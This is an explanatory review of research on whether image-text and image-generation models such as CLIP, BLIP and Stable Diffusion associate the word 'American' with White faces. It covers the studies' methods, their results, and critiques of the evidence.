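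Place names show which countries the captions describe most. *Where Do Images Come From?* (Basu, Bahl and colleagues, 2026) examined English captions for 20 common things, such as houses and flags, in three large collections. The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48% of the pictures that could be located. South America accounted for 1.8% in English captions but 26.4% in Spanish ones. The study did not cover people, but if caption writers mostly describe their own surroundings, American writers will often have no reason to mention that someone is American. The word will then appear mainly where nationality matters, as in sports, war or travel.

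We know much more about how closely models follow such counts for gender than for race. Girrbach and colleagues measured how often thousands of words for social roles and traits appeared in captions of pictures of women and of men. These counts predicted 57% to 71% of the variation in gender association in a CLIP model trained on the same data, depending on the test pictures. For two versions of Stable Diffusion, the figure was about 64%. Their results for race were inconclusive, because too few of the words appeared with people who weren't White.

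The relationship for Stable Diffusion also seemed S-shaped, with moderate imbalances in the data becoming more extreme in the pictures. Guidance would produce such a curve, but the researchers didn't test that explanation.

### How much of the amplification is real

A model amplifies a bias if the bias is stronger in its pictures than in its training data. Felix Friedrich and colleagues concluded in 2023 that Stable Diffusion does this for gender and occupation. Seshadri and colleagues suspected that much of the effect came from comparing prompts that didn't mention gender with training captions that sometimes did. In their data, women made up 25% of the engineers in training pictures and 10% of those in generated ones. But the share was also 10% among training pictures whose captions, like the prompts, didn't mention gender.

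The researchers generated 500 pictures for each of 62 occupations and four prompts. To measure amplification, they calculated how far the generated pictures were from an even split between men and women, then subtracted the same figure for the training pictures. They then repeated the comparison using training pictures whose captions increasingly resembled the prompts.

| Training captions used for comparison | Average amplification (percentage points) |
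|---|---|
| All captions naming the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only captions that don't mention gender | 8.66 |
| Captions most similar to the prompts | 6.76 |
| Most similar and not mentioning gender | 4.35 |
| The captions themselves, used as prompts | 0.68 |

Matching the captions removed about two-thirds of the apparent amplification. The remaining amplification was 1.11 points with the wording "a photo of the face of" someone and 8.72 points with "a portrait photo of" someone. The study excluded occupations where the majority gender differed between the training and generated pictures, so it provides little evidence about such reversals.

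The same mistake is possible with nationality. In the invented example, a generator that drew White faces for "American" 82% of the time would seem to amplify the 58% share by 24 points, but it would exactly match the share among pictures captioned "American". The exaggeration would come from the caption writers, and changing the sampler wouldn't remove it. Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting training captions to resemble what users type, which could help here if the new captions used "American" equally often for every group.

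The 0.68 figure probably doesn't rule out a large effect of guidance, even though people usually run Stable Diffusion with guidance well above 1. Many captions state the gender, and the model followed those 98% of the time. Others contain hints, such as clothing or an activity, that suggest a woman in some captions and a man in others. Guidance can exaggerate each hint and still leave the overall mix about the same. With the single prompt "an American person", guidance pushes every picture in the same direction, so the effects don't cancel out.

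The study couldn't separate the generator's effect from the text encoder's. Stable Diffusion's generator was trained on LAION, but the versions tested process prompts with CLIP's text encoder, which OpenAI trained on its private collection. Some of the system's associations with "American" therefore come from pictures that outsiders can't examine.

### Filtering and scale

Before training, developers discard much of what they collect. LAION-400M includes only pairs whose text and image CLIP judged to be sufficiently related. If CLIP already gave a lower score to an Asian American's photograph with the caption "American", that pair was more likely to be dropped, and the next model would learn from data that CLIP's association had shaped. This follows from how the filter works, but the size of the effect is unknown.

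Word filters can have a similar result. Wolfe and Caliskan cite a study of C4, a large collection of web text, in which Jesse Dodge and colleagues found that methods meant to prevent bias also removed text by and about marginalized groups. In a picture collection, such a filter might remove images captioned "African American", and with them many of the non-White faces that appear beside the word "American".

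Larger collections don't reliably solve the problem, though they seem to help in one respect. When Wolfe and Caliskan tested which portraits three models matched most closely to each US state, the results tracked the state's actual population better in models with more training data. The R² (the share of variation explained) was 0.33 for a model trained on 15 million pairs, 0.54 for one trained on 129 million and 0.74 for CLIP, trained on 400 million. But the three models also differ in design, and they tended to overestimate the number of Black, Asian and Latino residents.

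By contrast, Zahraa Al Sahili and two coauthors found, according to Girrbach and colleagues, that moving from LAION-400M to a version with 2 billion image-caption pairs doubled a CLIP-style model's gender skew and significantly increased its racial skew. When both were trained on 400 million pairs, OpenAI's CLIP had more racial bias than the LAION model but less gender bias. The choice of images and captions therefore matters at least as much as their number.

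Correcting one bias can also leave another in place or worsen it. *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* (Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared four CLIP models and found that the one whose developers had reduced its gender bias had the most racial bias.

### Race inside the text encoder

*Embedding Arithmetic* (2026) averages embeddings to find a direction for each of four racial groups, two genders, and their combinations. Adding one of these directions to a prompt's CLIP embedding steers the faces that the image generator FLUX produces. The method does not edit the embedding from FLUX's second text encoder, T5. At least in this system, then, race can be added to a prompt's embedding without changing the prompt's wording.

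*Negation without Confusion* (2026) treats the embedding of "dentist" as the sum of an occupational part and a male part, finds the male part by projecting the embedding onto that of "man", and subtracts it. A researcher could try the same with "American" and "White person". If subtraction made the faces more varied but left the flags and clothing in place, that would be good evidence that the text embedding carries the racial association. However, the method assumes that the embedding splits into two parts, and race may be harder than gender to separate from the other things a nationality word suggests.

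Prompt length probably matters as well. *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026) added words for age, sex and race to 36,562 chest X-ray reports and measured how far this moved each report's embedding in Stable Diffusion 2.1's text encoder. The embeddings moved 2.8 times as far for the shortest quarter of the reports as for the longest. If nationality words behave similarly, "American" has much more influence in "an American person" than in a long scene description, and tests with very short prompts will show close to its strongest effect.

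The text encoder may explain only part of the result. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) found that when prompts named no group, most of the text-to-image models it tested produced too many faces that a classifier judged to be White. Chinese models did this too, some of them with Chinese prompts, which suggests that the tendency lies partly in the image generator. In the guidance formula, this tendency corresponds to the factor p(x), which does not depend on the prompt. The word "American" might therefore have little effect on whether a model draws a White face for "an American person". Measuring that effect requires a comparison with faces drawn for "a person".

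## Tests of the association inside image-text models

Researchers can test for the association between "American" and White by measuring how closely an image-text model matches photographs of real people with particular words. Wolfe and Caliskan did this in 2022 with CLIP, SLIP and BLIP, all then less than two years old. Far more capable models have appeared since, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

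### The portraits and the three models

The portraits come from the Chicago Face Database, which psychologists built for research on race. It shows 597 volunteers who described themselves as Asian, Black, Latino or White. They all wear the same grey T-shirt and face the camera with a neutral expression against a white background, and every face takes up the same part of the picture. According to *RaceGAN* (2025), the volunteers are aged 17 to 65 and 109 of them are Asian. Later extensions added 88 multiracial and 142 Indian people, but the 2022 study used only the original set.

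This uniformity is the main strength of the design, because little varies in these portraits apart from the face and hair, whereas a web photograph may also contain a flag or a street sign. If a model treats two groups differently, the cause is almost certainly how the people look. *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives two reasons for preferring the database to FairFace, the collection used in the tests of the unmarked "person". The people in the database reported their own race, and its pictures are less cluttered.

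However, a model can use only a person's appearance. Someone who identifies as Latino may look White, Black or Asian to a viewer, so the results for the Latino group probably mix several perceived races.

The database's makers recruited all of these people in the United States, but some may not have been citizens. The study didn't check the models' answers against citizenship.

SLIP's training data came entirely from the photo site Flickr and was far smaller than CLIP's or BLIP's. SLIP was also trained to represent different crops of the same picture similarly. BLIP can write text as well as compare it with pictures. Most of BLIP's image-text training pairs came from LAION-400M, which had been filtered using CLIP, so agreement between CLIP and BLIP is weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated models would be.

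### How an embedding association test works

Caliskan and two colleagues introduced the embedding association test in 2017, as a version of the Implicit Association Test for word embeddings. For a face w and two lists of words, A and B, the first step is to compare average cosine similarities:

s(w) = average of cos(w, a) over A − average of cos(w, b) over B

A positive s means that the face is closer to the words in A. The second step compares two groups of faces, X and Y:

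d = (average s in X − average s in Y) / standard deviation of s

Suppose A contains words like "we", B contains words like "they", and there are three White and three Asian faces.

| Group | s for each face | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.010, 0.020, 0.030 | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| Asian | 0.005, 0.015, 0.025 | 0.015 | 0.010 |

The averages differ by 0.005, and dividing by the standard deviation of 0.010 gives a d of 0.5. If the scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen White face has about a 64% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen Asian face.

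All six faces in this example are closer to "we" than to "they". Subtracting 0.1 from every score would put all of them closer to "they", but d would still be 0.5 because the test, like the human version, measures only a difference between groups.

The size of d also depends on how much the faces vary, so a d of 0.5 doesn't mean that the groups are far apart in the embedding space. Identical shirts and backgrounds remove much of the variation found in ordinary photographs, so the same gap in similarity would probably give a smaller d for pictures from the web.

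For longer phrases, Wolfe and Caliskan used a single-category version of the test. It subtracts a phrase's average similarity to the other group's faces from its average similarity to the White faces, then divides the difference by the standard deviation of the similarities.

The original formulas take the standard deviation over both groups together. Because the groups in the database differ in size, the study instead used a pooled standard deviation, which combines the spread inside each group:

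pooled SD = √{[(N₁ − 1) × SD₁² + (N₂ − 1) × SD₂²] / (N₁ + N₂ − 2)}

The two methods give similar results when d is small. When the groups are far apart, the pooled version can give much larger values because its measure of spread excludes the gap between the groups.

### "We", patriots and immigrants

The first test used eight words for one's own group ("we", "our", "ourselves", "ours", "us", "familiar", "similar" and "here") and eight for outsiders ("they", "their", "themselves", "theirs", "them", "other", "others" and "there"). Devos and Banaji had used three of each with human participants.

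The other three tests used traits that Devos and Banaji's participants had considered most central to being American: patriotism, being born in the country, and treating people equally. Wolfe and Caliskan wrote one phrase for each trait, beginning "a photo of someone who" and ending "is patriotic", "is an immigrant to America", or "treats people of all races and backgrounds equally".

In the table, a positive d means the first item is closer to White faces than to the other group's faces. An asterisk marks results that were not statistically significant.

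| Test | Model | White vs Asian | White vs Black | White vs Latino |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We" over "they" | BLIP | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| | CLIP | 0.46 | −0.01* | 0.45 |
| | SLIP | 0.64 | 0.49 | −0.49 |
| Patriotic | BLIP | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| | CLIP | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| | SLIP | 0.35 | 1.23 | 0.15* |
| Immigrant | BLIP | −1.03 | −1.50 | −1.38 |
| | CLIP | −1.19 | −0.22 | −1.41 |
| | SLIP | −1.06 | 0.12* | −1.71 |
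| Equal treatment | BLIP | −0.97 | −3.10 | −1.09 |
| | CLIP | −1.31 | −1.96 | −0.37 |
| | SLIP | 0.84 | 1.05 | 0.05* |

The comparison between White and Asian faces gave the most consistent results. In the first three tests, all three models associated White faces more with "we" and patriotism, and Asian faces more with immigration. The immigration effects are also large. In CLIP, where d is −1.19, a random Asian face has about an 80% chance of matching the "immigrant" phrase better than a random White face.

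The results for Black faces are mixed. CLIP showed no difference between White and Black faces in the "we" test and only a small one in the immigrant test, where SLIP showed no significant difference. These results fit the two-axis model from psychology, in which people see Black Americans as relatively American. But BLIP associated Black faces with immigration even more strongly than it did Asian faces, which the two-axis model doesn't predict.

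SLIP also associated Latino faces with "we" more than White faces, and the difference was statistically significant. Wolfe and Caliskan expected CLIP to reflect society's associations better because SLIP had so little training data. It is reasonable to give SLIP's odd results less weight for that reason, but the same applies to its supporting results, including the largest White–Asian effect in the "we" test.

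The patriotism results only partly match those from human participants. Devos and Banaji's participants considered Asian Americans the least patriotic group, but among the models, only BLIP had its largest gap between White and Asian faces. The largest gap was between White and Latino faces in CLIP, and between White and Black faces in SLIP.

None of the four tests uses the word "American". They measure ideas related to American identity, whereas a direct test would have compared the portraits with a phrase such as "a photo of an American". The words "we", "they" and "patriotic" don't refer to a particular country, and the immigrant phrase concerns birthplace. The human participants had tended to pair "we" with faces of their own ethnic group, and a model trained on captions could associate "we" with the people caption writers know, whatever their nationality.

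### Equal treatment

The tests of equal treatment produced the largest effects but the least clear evidence. In CLIP and BLIP, the phrase about equal treatment was closer to Asian, Black and Latino faces than to White faces. In SLIP, it was closer to White faces than to Asian or Black faces, with effect sizes of 0.84 and 1.05.

Wolfe and Caliskan interpret the CLIP and BLIP results as agreeing with the human survey, whose participants considered White Americans less egalitarian than Asian or African Americans. But the same participants also named equal treatment as a core American trait, so if White faces had been closer to the phrase, that could also have counted as evidence that the models link White with American. Because either result could have supported this conclusion, the test is weak evidence for it.

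The phrase may have matched minority faces in CLIP and BLIP simply because it contains the word "races", and not because the models had learned anything about who treats others fairly. Captions mention race more often for people who aren't White, and Hamidieh and colleagues cite earlier work in which terms related to race were more strongly associated with people of color. Replacing "people of all races and backgrounds" with "everyone" would be an easy test of this explanation.

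BLIP's value of −3.10 is so large partly because it was calculated with the pooled standard deviation. With the original formula and two groups of equal size, d can barely go above 2 or below −2, and BLIP's value would be about −1.7, which is still a very strong effect.

Low p-values indicate that a result would probably hold for other faces from the same groups. They don't show whether it would hold for other wordings, and each of the three traits was tested with a single phrase. Wolfe and Caliskan acknowledge that changing a prompt will change the result in some cases.

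The study used the most downloaded version of CLIP from one software library, which does not represent all CLIP models. *Surgeons Are Indian Males and Speech Therapists Are White Females* (2025) compared the 100 best-matching faces for healthcare jobs in four CLIP-type models. Men made up 39.0% to 63.0% of the matches, depending on the model. One model mostly returned Indian faces, while another often returned Latino or Black faces as well.

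### Matching faces with US states

Wolfe and Caliskan also tested whether the models had learned where different groups live. For each state and the District of Columbia, they took 108 portraits from each of the four groups and ranked all 432 by their similarity to "a photo of someone who lives in" that state. They then counted how many of the top 108 came from each group. Since some groups had more than 108 people, they repeated this with 1,000 random selections and averaged the counts.

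CLIP's counts followed the 2019 census estimates closely. Across the states, the correlation between a group's share of the matches and its share of the population was 0.90 for Black people, 0.84 for White people, 0.81 for Latino people and 0.75 for Asian people. The correlations were lower for BLIP (0.58 to 0.72) and SLIP (0.42 to 0.57).

Compared with the census, the models generally returned too many Asian and Black faces and too few White ones. Wolfe and Caliskan concluded that the link between White and American reflects attitudes about identity as well as White people's position as the largest group.

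That conclusion doesn't follow, because each group made up 25% of the pool of portraits. A model that had learned nothing about a state would return about 25% from each group, and a model that had learned a little would return shares somewhere between 25% and the true ones. In an invented state, a model that gets exactly halfway would return these shares:

| Group | Share of population | Share of matches |
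|---|---|---|
| White | 80% | 52.5% |
| Black | 10% | 17.5% |
| Latino | 7% | 16% |
| Asian | 3% | 14% |

White people are underrepresented and everyone else is overrepresented, though the model has no attitudes about identity. If the model moved halfway from a common starting point to the census figure for every state, its correlation with the census would be 1. A partly successful model would therefore produce both high correlations and an apparent shortage of White faces.

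Contrastive training can also exaggerate the number of minority faces, because it measures how much more often an image and a text occur together than they would by chance. Suppose a state is 35% Black and 60% White, in a country that is 13% Black and 60% White. The Black share of the population is 2.7 times as high in the state as in the country, while the White share is the same. An ideal contrastive model would rank Black faces first for that state, though most of its residents are White.

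The state test is therefore weak evidence about "American". A general link between America and White faces would affect all the states alike, so it wouldn't show up in correlations across states. It might show up in the average White share, but the balanced pool pulls that share towards 25%. Comparing the state prompts with "a photo of someone", using the same pool, would separate the effect of naming an American place from the model's default.

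### State rankings and implicit bias

The study then compared the rankings with eight years of Project Implicit data on racial bias. White test-takers showed more implicit bias in states for which the models returned more Black faces, with correlations of 0.64 for CLIP and 0.69 for BLIP. The actual Black share of the population had a correlation of 0.60 with the same bias scores. Among Black test-takers, pro-White bias was lower in states for which the models returned more Black faces (−0.55 for CLIP and −0.41 for BLIP).

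Because the models predicted White bias slightly better than the census did, Wolfe and Caliskan suggested that bias may be stronger where White people's status as the typical residents seems threatened. The idea has some support from psychology, but these results add very little. There are only about 51 data points, and CLIP's Black share has a correlation of 0.90 with the census share, so the two are almost the same variable. Williams's test, a standard test for comparing correlations that share a variable, gives a p-value of about 0.4 for CLIP's advantage over the census and about 0.3 for BLIP's, so differences of this size could easily arise by chance.

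### BLIP's answers about who is American

In the question-answering experiment, Wolfe and Caliskan gave BLIP each portrait with the question "Is this person an American?" and counted the answers.

| Self-identified group | Answered "yes" |
|---|---|
| White | 96.7% |
| Black | 68.5% |
| Latino | 61.1% |
| Asian | 2.8% |

The 2.8% for the Asian group is three people out of 109. The groups rank in the same order as they did in the "American" ratings that Stanford students gave to US-born faces, but the gaps between them are much wider here.

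The second question was "What state does this person live in?" For White portraits, BLIP's answers were all US states, including New York for 65.0% and Ohio for 29.0%. For Black portraits, the answers included New York and South Carolina, at 46.7% each, and South Africa, at 3.1%. For Latino portraits, they included California, at 63.9%, and New York, at 26.9%. For Asian portraits, the most common answer was China, at 53.2%, followed by California, at 33.9%.

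"State" can also mean a country, so "China" is a possible answer to the question. But BLIP answered with a US state for more than 97% of the other portraits. Asian faces seem to have changed which meaning of "state" the model used, as well as its answer.

BLIP placed at least 90.8% of the Latino people in California or New York but answered that 38.9% of them were not American, so at least 29.7% must have received both answers. Wolfe and Caliskan take this as a sign that BLIP associates "American" with more than living in the country. Both answers could be true of the same person, since many US residents aren't citizens, and there is no reason to think BLIP used one answer to work out the other. But a plain portrait doesn't show whether someone is a citizen or only a resident, so the gap must come from how strongly BLIP had learned to connect faces with each word.

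### Race in BLIP's captions

The captions show which details BLIP added unprompted. Wolfe and Caliskan generated them at five settings of top-p, which controls how many possible next words BLIP samples from. At 0.5, it samples only from the most likely words that together make up half of the probability, and higher values allow more varied text. Below 0.5, nearly every caption was something like "a photo of a man wearing a grey shirt".

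At every setting from 0.5 to 0.9, BLIP's captions mentioned race for some Asian and Black people but never for White people. The rates varied widely across settings, from 12.8% to 36.7% for Asian people and from 2.0% to 18.3% for Black people. For Latino people, the captions mentioned race only when describing them as Asian or Black.

When a caption named a Black person's race, it used "African American" 92.9% of the time. When a caption named an Asian person's race, it always used "Asian" and never "Asian American". This difference resembles the crowd workers' answers in the VQA dataset. It also matches BLIP's answers to the direct question, which classified most Black people but almost no Asian people as American.

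Some captions contained offensive terms or invented details. BLIP described a few Asian and Latina women as "oriental", Black people as having afros or dreadlocks that they didn't have, and men in grey T-shirts as wearing black ties. It evidently drew on associations as well as the picture.

### One question and a yes or no

The gap between 96.7% and 2.8% may overstate the difference, because a count of yes and no answers can make a small difference in probability look large. BLIP could have answered "I don't know", but it always answered this question yes or no. Suppose its probability of "yes" averaged 0.55 for White portraits and 0.45 for Asian ones, with a standard deviation of 0.027 in each group. If it always gave the more likely answer, it would answer "yes" for 97% of the White portraits and 3% of the Asian ones.

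The published counts don't show whether BLIP's leaning was this slight. BLIP often answered "China" to the second question, which didn't mention nationality, and this suggests a stronger leaning. The effect on anyone who relies on the answers is the same either way.

*Ask Me Again Differently* (2025) tests newer models on 100 personality traits. It uses five wordings of the question for each trait instead of one, and records the probability of "yes" for each of 5,010 pictures, not just the answer. The traits don't include nationality, but the same method would work for "American". Useful wordings would include "Is this person an American citizen?" and "Could this person be an American?" The correct answer to the second is yes for every portrait, so it would test whether a model rules out that an Asian person could be American or only predicts that the person pictured isn't.

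The 2022 study also asked about only one nationality. If BLIP had answered "yes" to "Is this person a German?" for most White portraits, its answers about Americans would partly reflect a general link between White faces and Western countries. The results therefore show that BLIP treated Asian faces as not American, but they can't establish whether it associated White faces with Americans more than with other Western nationalities.

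### Later tests of faces and nationality

No one appears to have published a repetition of the BLIP experiment with a current multimodal model. The closest later test is *Cultural Awareness in Vision-Language Models*, which matched FairFace photographs with texts such as "A person from China". BLIP-2 matched 67% of White faces with the United States and 80% of Black faces with the Democratic Republic of Congo, although the United States was also an option for the Black faces.

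This test can't show whether the exclusion of Asian Americans has continued. The researchers gave each racial group its own list of countries, and only the lists for White and Black faces included the United States. Asian and Latino faces could not be matched with it, however the model represented them.

BLIP-2's most common match for White faces also changed with the adjective in the text. It was Ukraine for "a smart person", Germany for "a creative person" and the United States for "a criminal person". Whether a model links White faces with America may therefore depend on the wording.

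In *VIGNETTE*, Raj, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested LLaVA-1.6, Llama 3.2 Vision and DeepSeek-VL2, three newer models that answer questions about pictures. They used the image generator FLUX to generate pictures of people from prompts that named an identity, including nationalities, and then put two people side by side. In one task, the model had to choose which of the two was doing a certain activity, and the answer options identified them only by those identities. If one person was generated as French and the other as German, the model had to use their appearance to tell which was which.

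The models scored well on images of Russian and French people and poorly on images of German and Greek people. But a generated person is French only because the prompt contained that word. A high score therefore means that the tested model and FLUX associate a similar appearance with the word "French", whether or not French people look that way.

The same study had the models choose which person was struggling with an activity. They chose American and British people less often than average, and Indian and Middle Eastern people more often. They were also more likely to choose Vietnamese or Indian people when the other person was Western. The answer options named the nationalities, so these choices could depend on the words as well as the faces.

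Howard, Su and Fraser (2026), in *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models*, tried to separate the effects of words and pictures. They showed models sets of pictures of the same person in different religious, national or economic settings and asked what the person's values were. They then checked whether the differences between settings resembled those in international surveys. For nationality, the match with the surveys depended mainly on the text, while for religion and economic status it depended strongly on the picture. The study concerns values, not citizenship, but its results suggest that a test of faces should use nationality words only in the question itself.

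Testing the effect of the face alone requires changing the face while keeping the setting fixed. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) does this by editing only the face in a real photograph. The model must then choose between two versions in response to questions about income, education and safety. Asking which version is more likely to show an American would show whether the person's apparent race affects the answer when the clothes and background stay the same.

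In *Picturing Perceptions*, Khanna, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed a much newer model, GPT-5, pairs of the original portraits from the Chicago Face Database and asked which person was likely to earn more. Compared with official earnings data, GPT-5's choices were more biased than those of 283 American adults, and it underestimated the earnings of all four groups of women. GPT-5 is far more capable than BLIP, so capability alone doesn't prevent a model from judging people by their faces. Whether the same is true of nationality is still unknown.

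### Models that refuse to answer

Some newer models would decline the question that BLIP answered. When OpenAI added picture input to GPT-4, it made the model refuse most requests to identify sensitive traits, according to the *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023). It also added refusals for "ungrounded inferences" about people, meaning conclusions that neither the picture nor the text justifies. One example is an answer to "what job does she have?" about a picture of a woman.

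OpenAI called this a conservative approach. Blind people testing an app based on the model wanted descriptions of the faces around them, which the approach restricts. The company said it was designing safeguards that would let the app describe a person's features without naming the person.

Later models had similar training. OpenAI (2025) reported that its o3 model correctly refused ungrounded inferences 99% of the time for ordinary requests and 92% of the time for requests designed to get around the refusals. The smaller o4-mini scored 95% and 81%. The published examples don't mention nationality, but answering "Is this person an American?" from a plain portrait fits the definition of an ungrounded inference.

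In the study of values by Howard and colleagues, Google's Gemma-4-31B refused more than 90% of the questions, so they analyzed it separately from the six models in their main results. One of those six was an earlier Gemma model, so refusal can change between versions, and a test of one model may not apply to its successor.

Refusals are harder to count than yes-or-no answers. *CSR-Bench* (2026), a test of safety and reliability in multimodal models, counts any statement that appearance is not a reliable guide as a refusal, even if the model never declines outright. If a model were asked whether someone is American, the answer "I can't be sure, but probably not" would most likely count as a refusal, even though it gives the user a guess that might depend on race.

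Leaving refusals out of the results can also hide a difference between groups. Suppose a model is shown 100 White and 100 Asian faces and asked whether each person is American. It refuses to answer for 50 of the White faces and 90 of the Asian ones, and answers "yes" for the rest. The "yes" rate among its answers is 100% for both groups, even though it called 50 White people and only 10 Asian people American. A fair test would report the refusals for each group separately.

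Some researchers word their questions to make refusals less likely. The face-editing study uses a prompt that presents the task as academic research and asks the model to approximate how people in society might judge others, even if the judgments are stereotypes. This wording produces more answers, but if a model picks the White face as more American under those instructions, its answer may only reflect the fact that many people hold the stereotype.

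*Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) gives examples in which a model refused to edit a photograph to suggest a particular ethnicity, on the grounds that doing so could reinforce stereotypes. But such refusals depend on the request mentioning ethnicity openly. A request for "an American person" doesn't mention it, and CLIP cannot refuse, so a photo search built on CLIP will rank every face by how well it matches those words.

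## Faces generated from "American" and other nationality words

Unlike a photo search, which ranks existing faces, an image generator creates new ones. To test whether a generator associates "American" with White, anyone can prompt it for a few hundred Americans and count how many look White. Researchers have more often measured something related, such as skin brightness, overall similarity or clothing, or have counted faces by race for prompts that omit the word "American".

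### Portraits altered towards "an American person"

Wolfe and Caliskan ran their 2022 experiment with the image generator VQGAN, guided by CLIP, because the public did not yet have access to a version of OpenAI's generators DALL-E or GLIDE that could draw people.

The researchers first gave the program only the text "an American person". It tended to draw flags, bald eagles and the word "American", and it put people in different parts of the frame. The people it drew were White and mostly blonde, but the results were too inconsistent to support a numerical claim.

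In the main experiment, the program started from the same portraits that the researchers had shown to BLIP. Over 200 rounds, it changed each portrait to match "an American person" more closely. The researchers tracked the average brightness of a small square of forehead just above the eyebrows.

| Self-identified group | Rise in forehead brightness at its peak |
|---|---|
| Black | 35% |
| Latino | 20.4% |
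| White | 15.7% |
| Asian | 13% |

The average brightness of the Black portraits rose from 134.84 to 181.89 in the first 80 rounds, on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). Black and Asian faces got darker in the first ten rounds, but lightening had begun by round 20 and continued until round 80, when the program began to add flags and eagles. After round 100 the measured brightness fell again, because a flag or long blonde hair tended to cover the forehead.

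### Lighter skin without a comparison

The experiment had no control prompt, so the lightening could come from "American", from "person" or from the generator itself. If the program had also altered the portraits towards "a person" or "a Nigerian person", the difference between the runs would show the effect of the word "American".

The White portraits suggest that at least some of the lightening had nothing to do with race. If the program had lightened people only by making them look White, it would probably have lightened the White portraits very little, but it lightened them by 15.7%, more than the Asian portraits. If it lightens any face by 15.7%, that leaves about 19 percentage points of additional lightening for the Black portraits, 5 for the Latino ones and none for the Asian ones.

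Even those 19 points may not reflect race, since the same increase is a larger percentage of a lower starting value. A generator that moved the brightness of every forehead halfway to 230, whatever the prompt, would reproduce the figures for Black and White portraits without associating "American" with anything. A forehead that starts at 134.84, the real average for the Black portraits, would reach about 182, a rise of 35%. One that starts at 175, an invented value, would reach 202.5, a rise of 15.7%.

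Wolfe and Caliskan used a version of VQGAN trained on WikiArt, a collection of artworks, because the versions meant for photographic faces often left out the eyes or nose. Painters often put a highlight on the forehead, so a generator trained on paintings might brighten the forehead regardless of the prompt.

Brightness is also a poor measure of perceived race. Many East Asian people have skin as light as many White people's, so a program could make an Asian face look White to viewers without changing its brightness much. The study didn't have viewers or a classifier judge the race of the finished faces.

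General brightening wouldn't produce the flags, so the program was clearly responding to "American". The long blonde hair is also harder to attribute to brightening, and it suggests a White person much more specifically than a bright forehead does. But the study doesn't count how many portraits acquired blonde hair, and without a control we don't know whether the prompt "a person" would have added it too. CLIP also guided every change, so the experiment can't independently confirm the embedding tests on CLIP.

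### The face of "a person"

The missing control matters because generators also tend to draw light skin for "a person". In *A Friendly Face*, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi (2023) asked DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion 1.5 for a "portrait of a person", 24 times each, in October 2022. The three researchers rated the skin tone in every picture. The average was on the lighter side for all three systems, though less so for DALL-E 2, which OpenAI had modified to give more varied results for prompts like this one.

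Fraser and colleagues describe two ways a system can handle a detail that the prompt leaves out. It can keep the detail ambiguous, for instance by showing someone from behind, or vary it between pictures. Across all their prompts, which also included traits such as "friendly" and "poor", only 1% to 6% of the pictures, depending on the system, had no visible skin color according to at least one rater. This is expected, because asking for a portrait discourages ambiguity. Varying skin color is therefore the only realistic way for a portrait generator to avoid suggesting that people have one typical skin color.

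### Stable Diffusion's people from 27 countries

Ghosh and Caliskan (2023), in *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, compared the faces that Stable Diffusion 2.1 generated for "a person" with those it generated for people from particular places. They wrote 136 prompts, all beginning "a front-facing photo of". Four asked for a person, a man, a woman or a person of nonbinary gender, and the other 132 combined each of these descriptions with one of six continents or 27 countries. They generated 50 pictures for each prompt, 6,800 in all, and let the starting noise vary as it would for an ordinary user.

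To compare two prompts, the researchers turned each picture into a CLIP embedding and averaged the cosine similarity over all 2,500 pairs of one picture from each prompt. Pictures generated from "a person" were most similar to those generated from "a person from the USA".

| "A person from ..." | Average similarity to "a person" |
|---|---|
| USA | 0.77 |
| UK | 0.76 |
| Australia | 0.74 |
| Germany | 0.71 |
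| Canada | 0.68 |
| Russia | 0.61 |
| Japan | 0.47 |
| Mexico | 0.47 |
| Brazil | 0.46 |
| Argentina | 0.44 |
| India | 0.43 |
| South Africa | 0.37 |
| Ethiopia | 0.34 |
| Papua New Guinea | 0.31 |

Ghosh and Caliskan saw light-skinned faces in the images for "a person" and for the highest-scoring places, and dark-skinned faces in those for the lowest-scoring places. They saw no Indigenous people among the Americans, though they note this is hard to verify by eye. Stable Diffusion seems to have generated much the same light-skinned person whether or not the prompt mentioned the United States.

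The default person also most closely resembled a man. "A person" had a similarity of 0.64 to "a man", 0.59 to "a woman" and 0.41 to "a person of nonbinary gender". With "from the USA" added to each prompt, the order was the same, at 0.66, 0.57 and 0.51.

### What the similarity scores measure

A similarity of 0.77 measures how close the CLIP embeddings of two sets of pictures are, not what share of the faces are White. These embeddings also reflect clothing, hair, age, background and photographic style, so two sets can score high for reasons unrelated to race. Two sets showing only Japanese people could score just as high.

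The scores suggest that something besides race is involved. The United States and Russia both have White majorities, yet they score 0.77 and 0.61, a wider gap than the one between Russia and Japan. Argentina, where most people have largely European ancestry, scores lower than Japan. Either Stable Diffusion drew Argentines with darker skin than most have, or some other feature of the pictures made them differ from those for "a person".

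The score also depends on how varied the pictures are. If each picture's embedding is first scaled to length 1, the average of all 2,500 similarities equals the dot product of the two prompts' average embeddings. Embeddings of varied pictures point in different directions, so their average is shorter and the score is lower. Even two batches of pictures from the same prompt would therefore score below 1. Without the score for two batches of "a person" pictures, it is hard to say how close 0.77 comes to a perfect match.

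The American pictures were among the most varied. Ghosh and Caliskan compared the pictures generated from each prompt with one another and found a variance between 0.10 and 0.12 for the United States, the UK, Australia, Germany, New Zealand and Canada. For Ethiopia, Egypt, Bangladesh and Papua New Guinea, it was below 0.01. They connect this with earlier evidence that models represent privileged groups in more varied ways and reduce others to a single type. Variety in an embedding isn't the same as racial diversity, so the Americans could differ in age, hairstyle and setting while nearly all of them looked White.

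Scoring the pictures with CLIP raises another problem, because Stable Diffusion also relies on CLIP embeddings to follow its prompts. Ghosh and Caliskan see this overlap as a reason to use CLIP, but CLIP tends not to mark White faces by race, so it might place a White American closer to "a person" than a human viewer would. They also graded each pair of pictures by eye, from "very similar" to "very dissimilar", and their grades agreed closely with the scores (a Cohen's kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). CLIP therefore probably didn't create the pattern, but the human grades, like the CLIP scores, measure general resemblance and not race.

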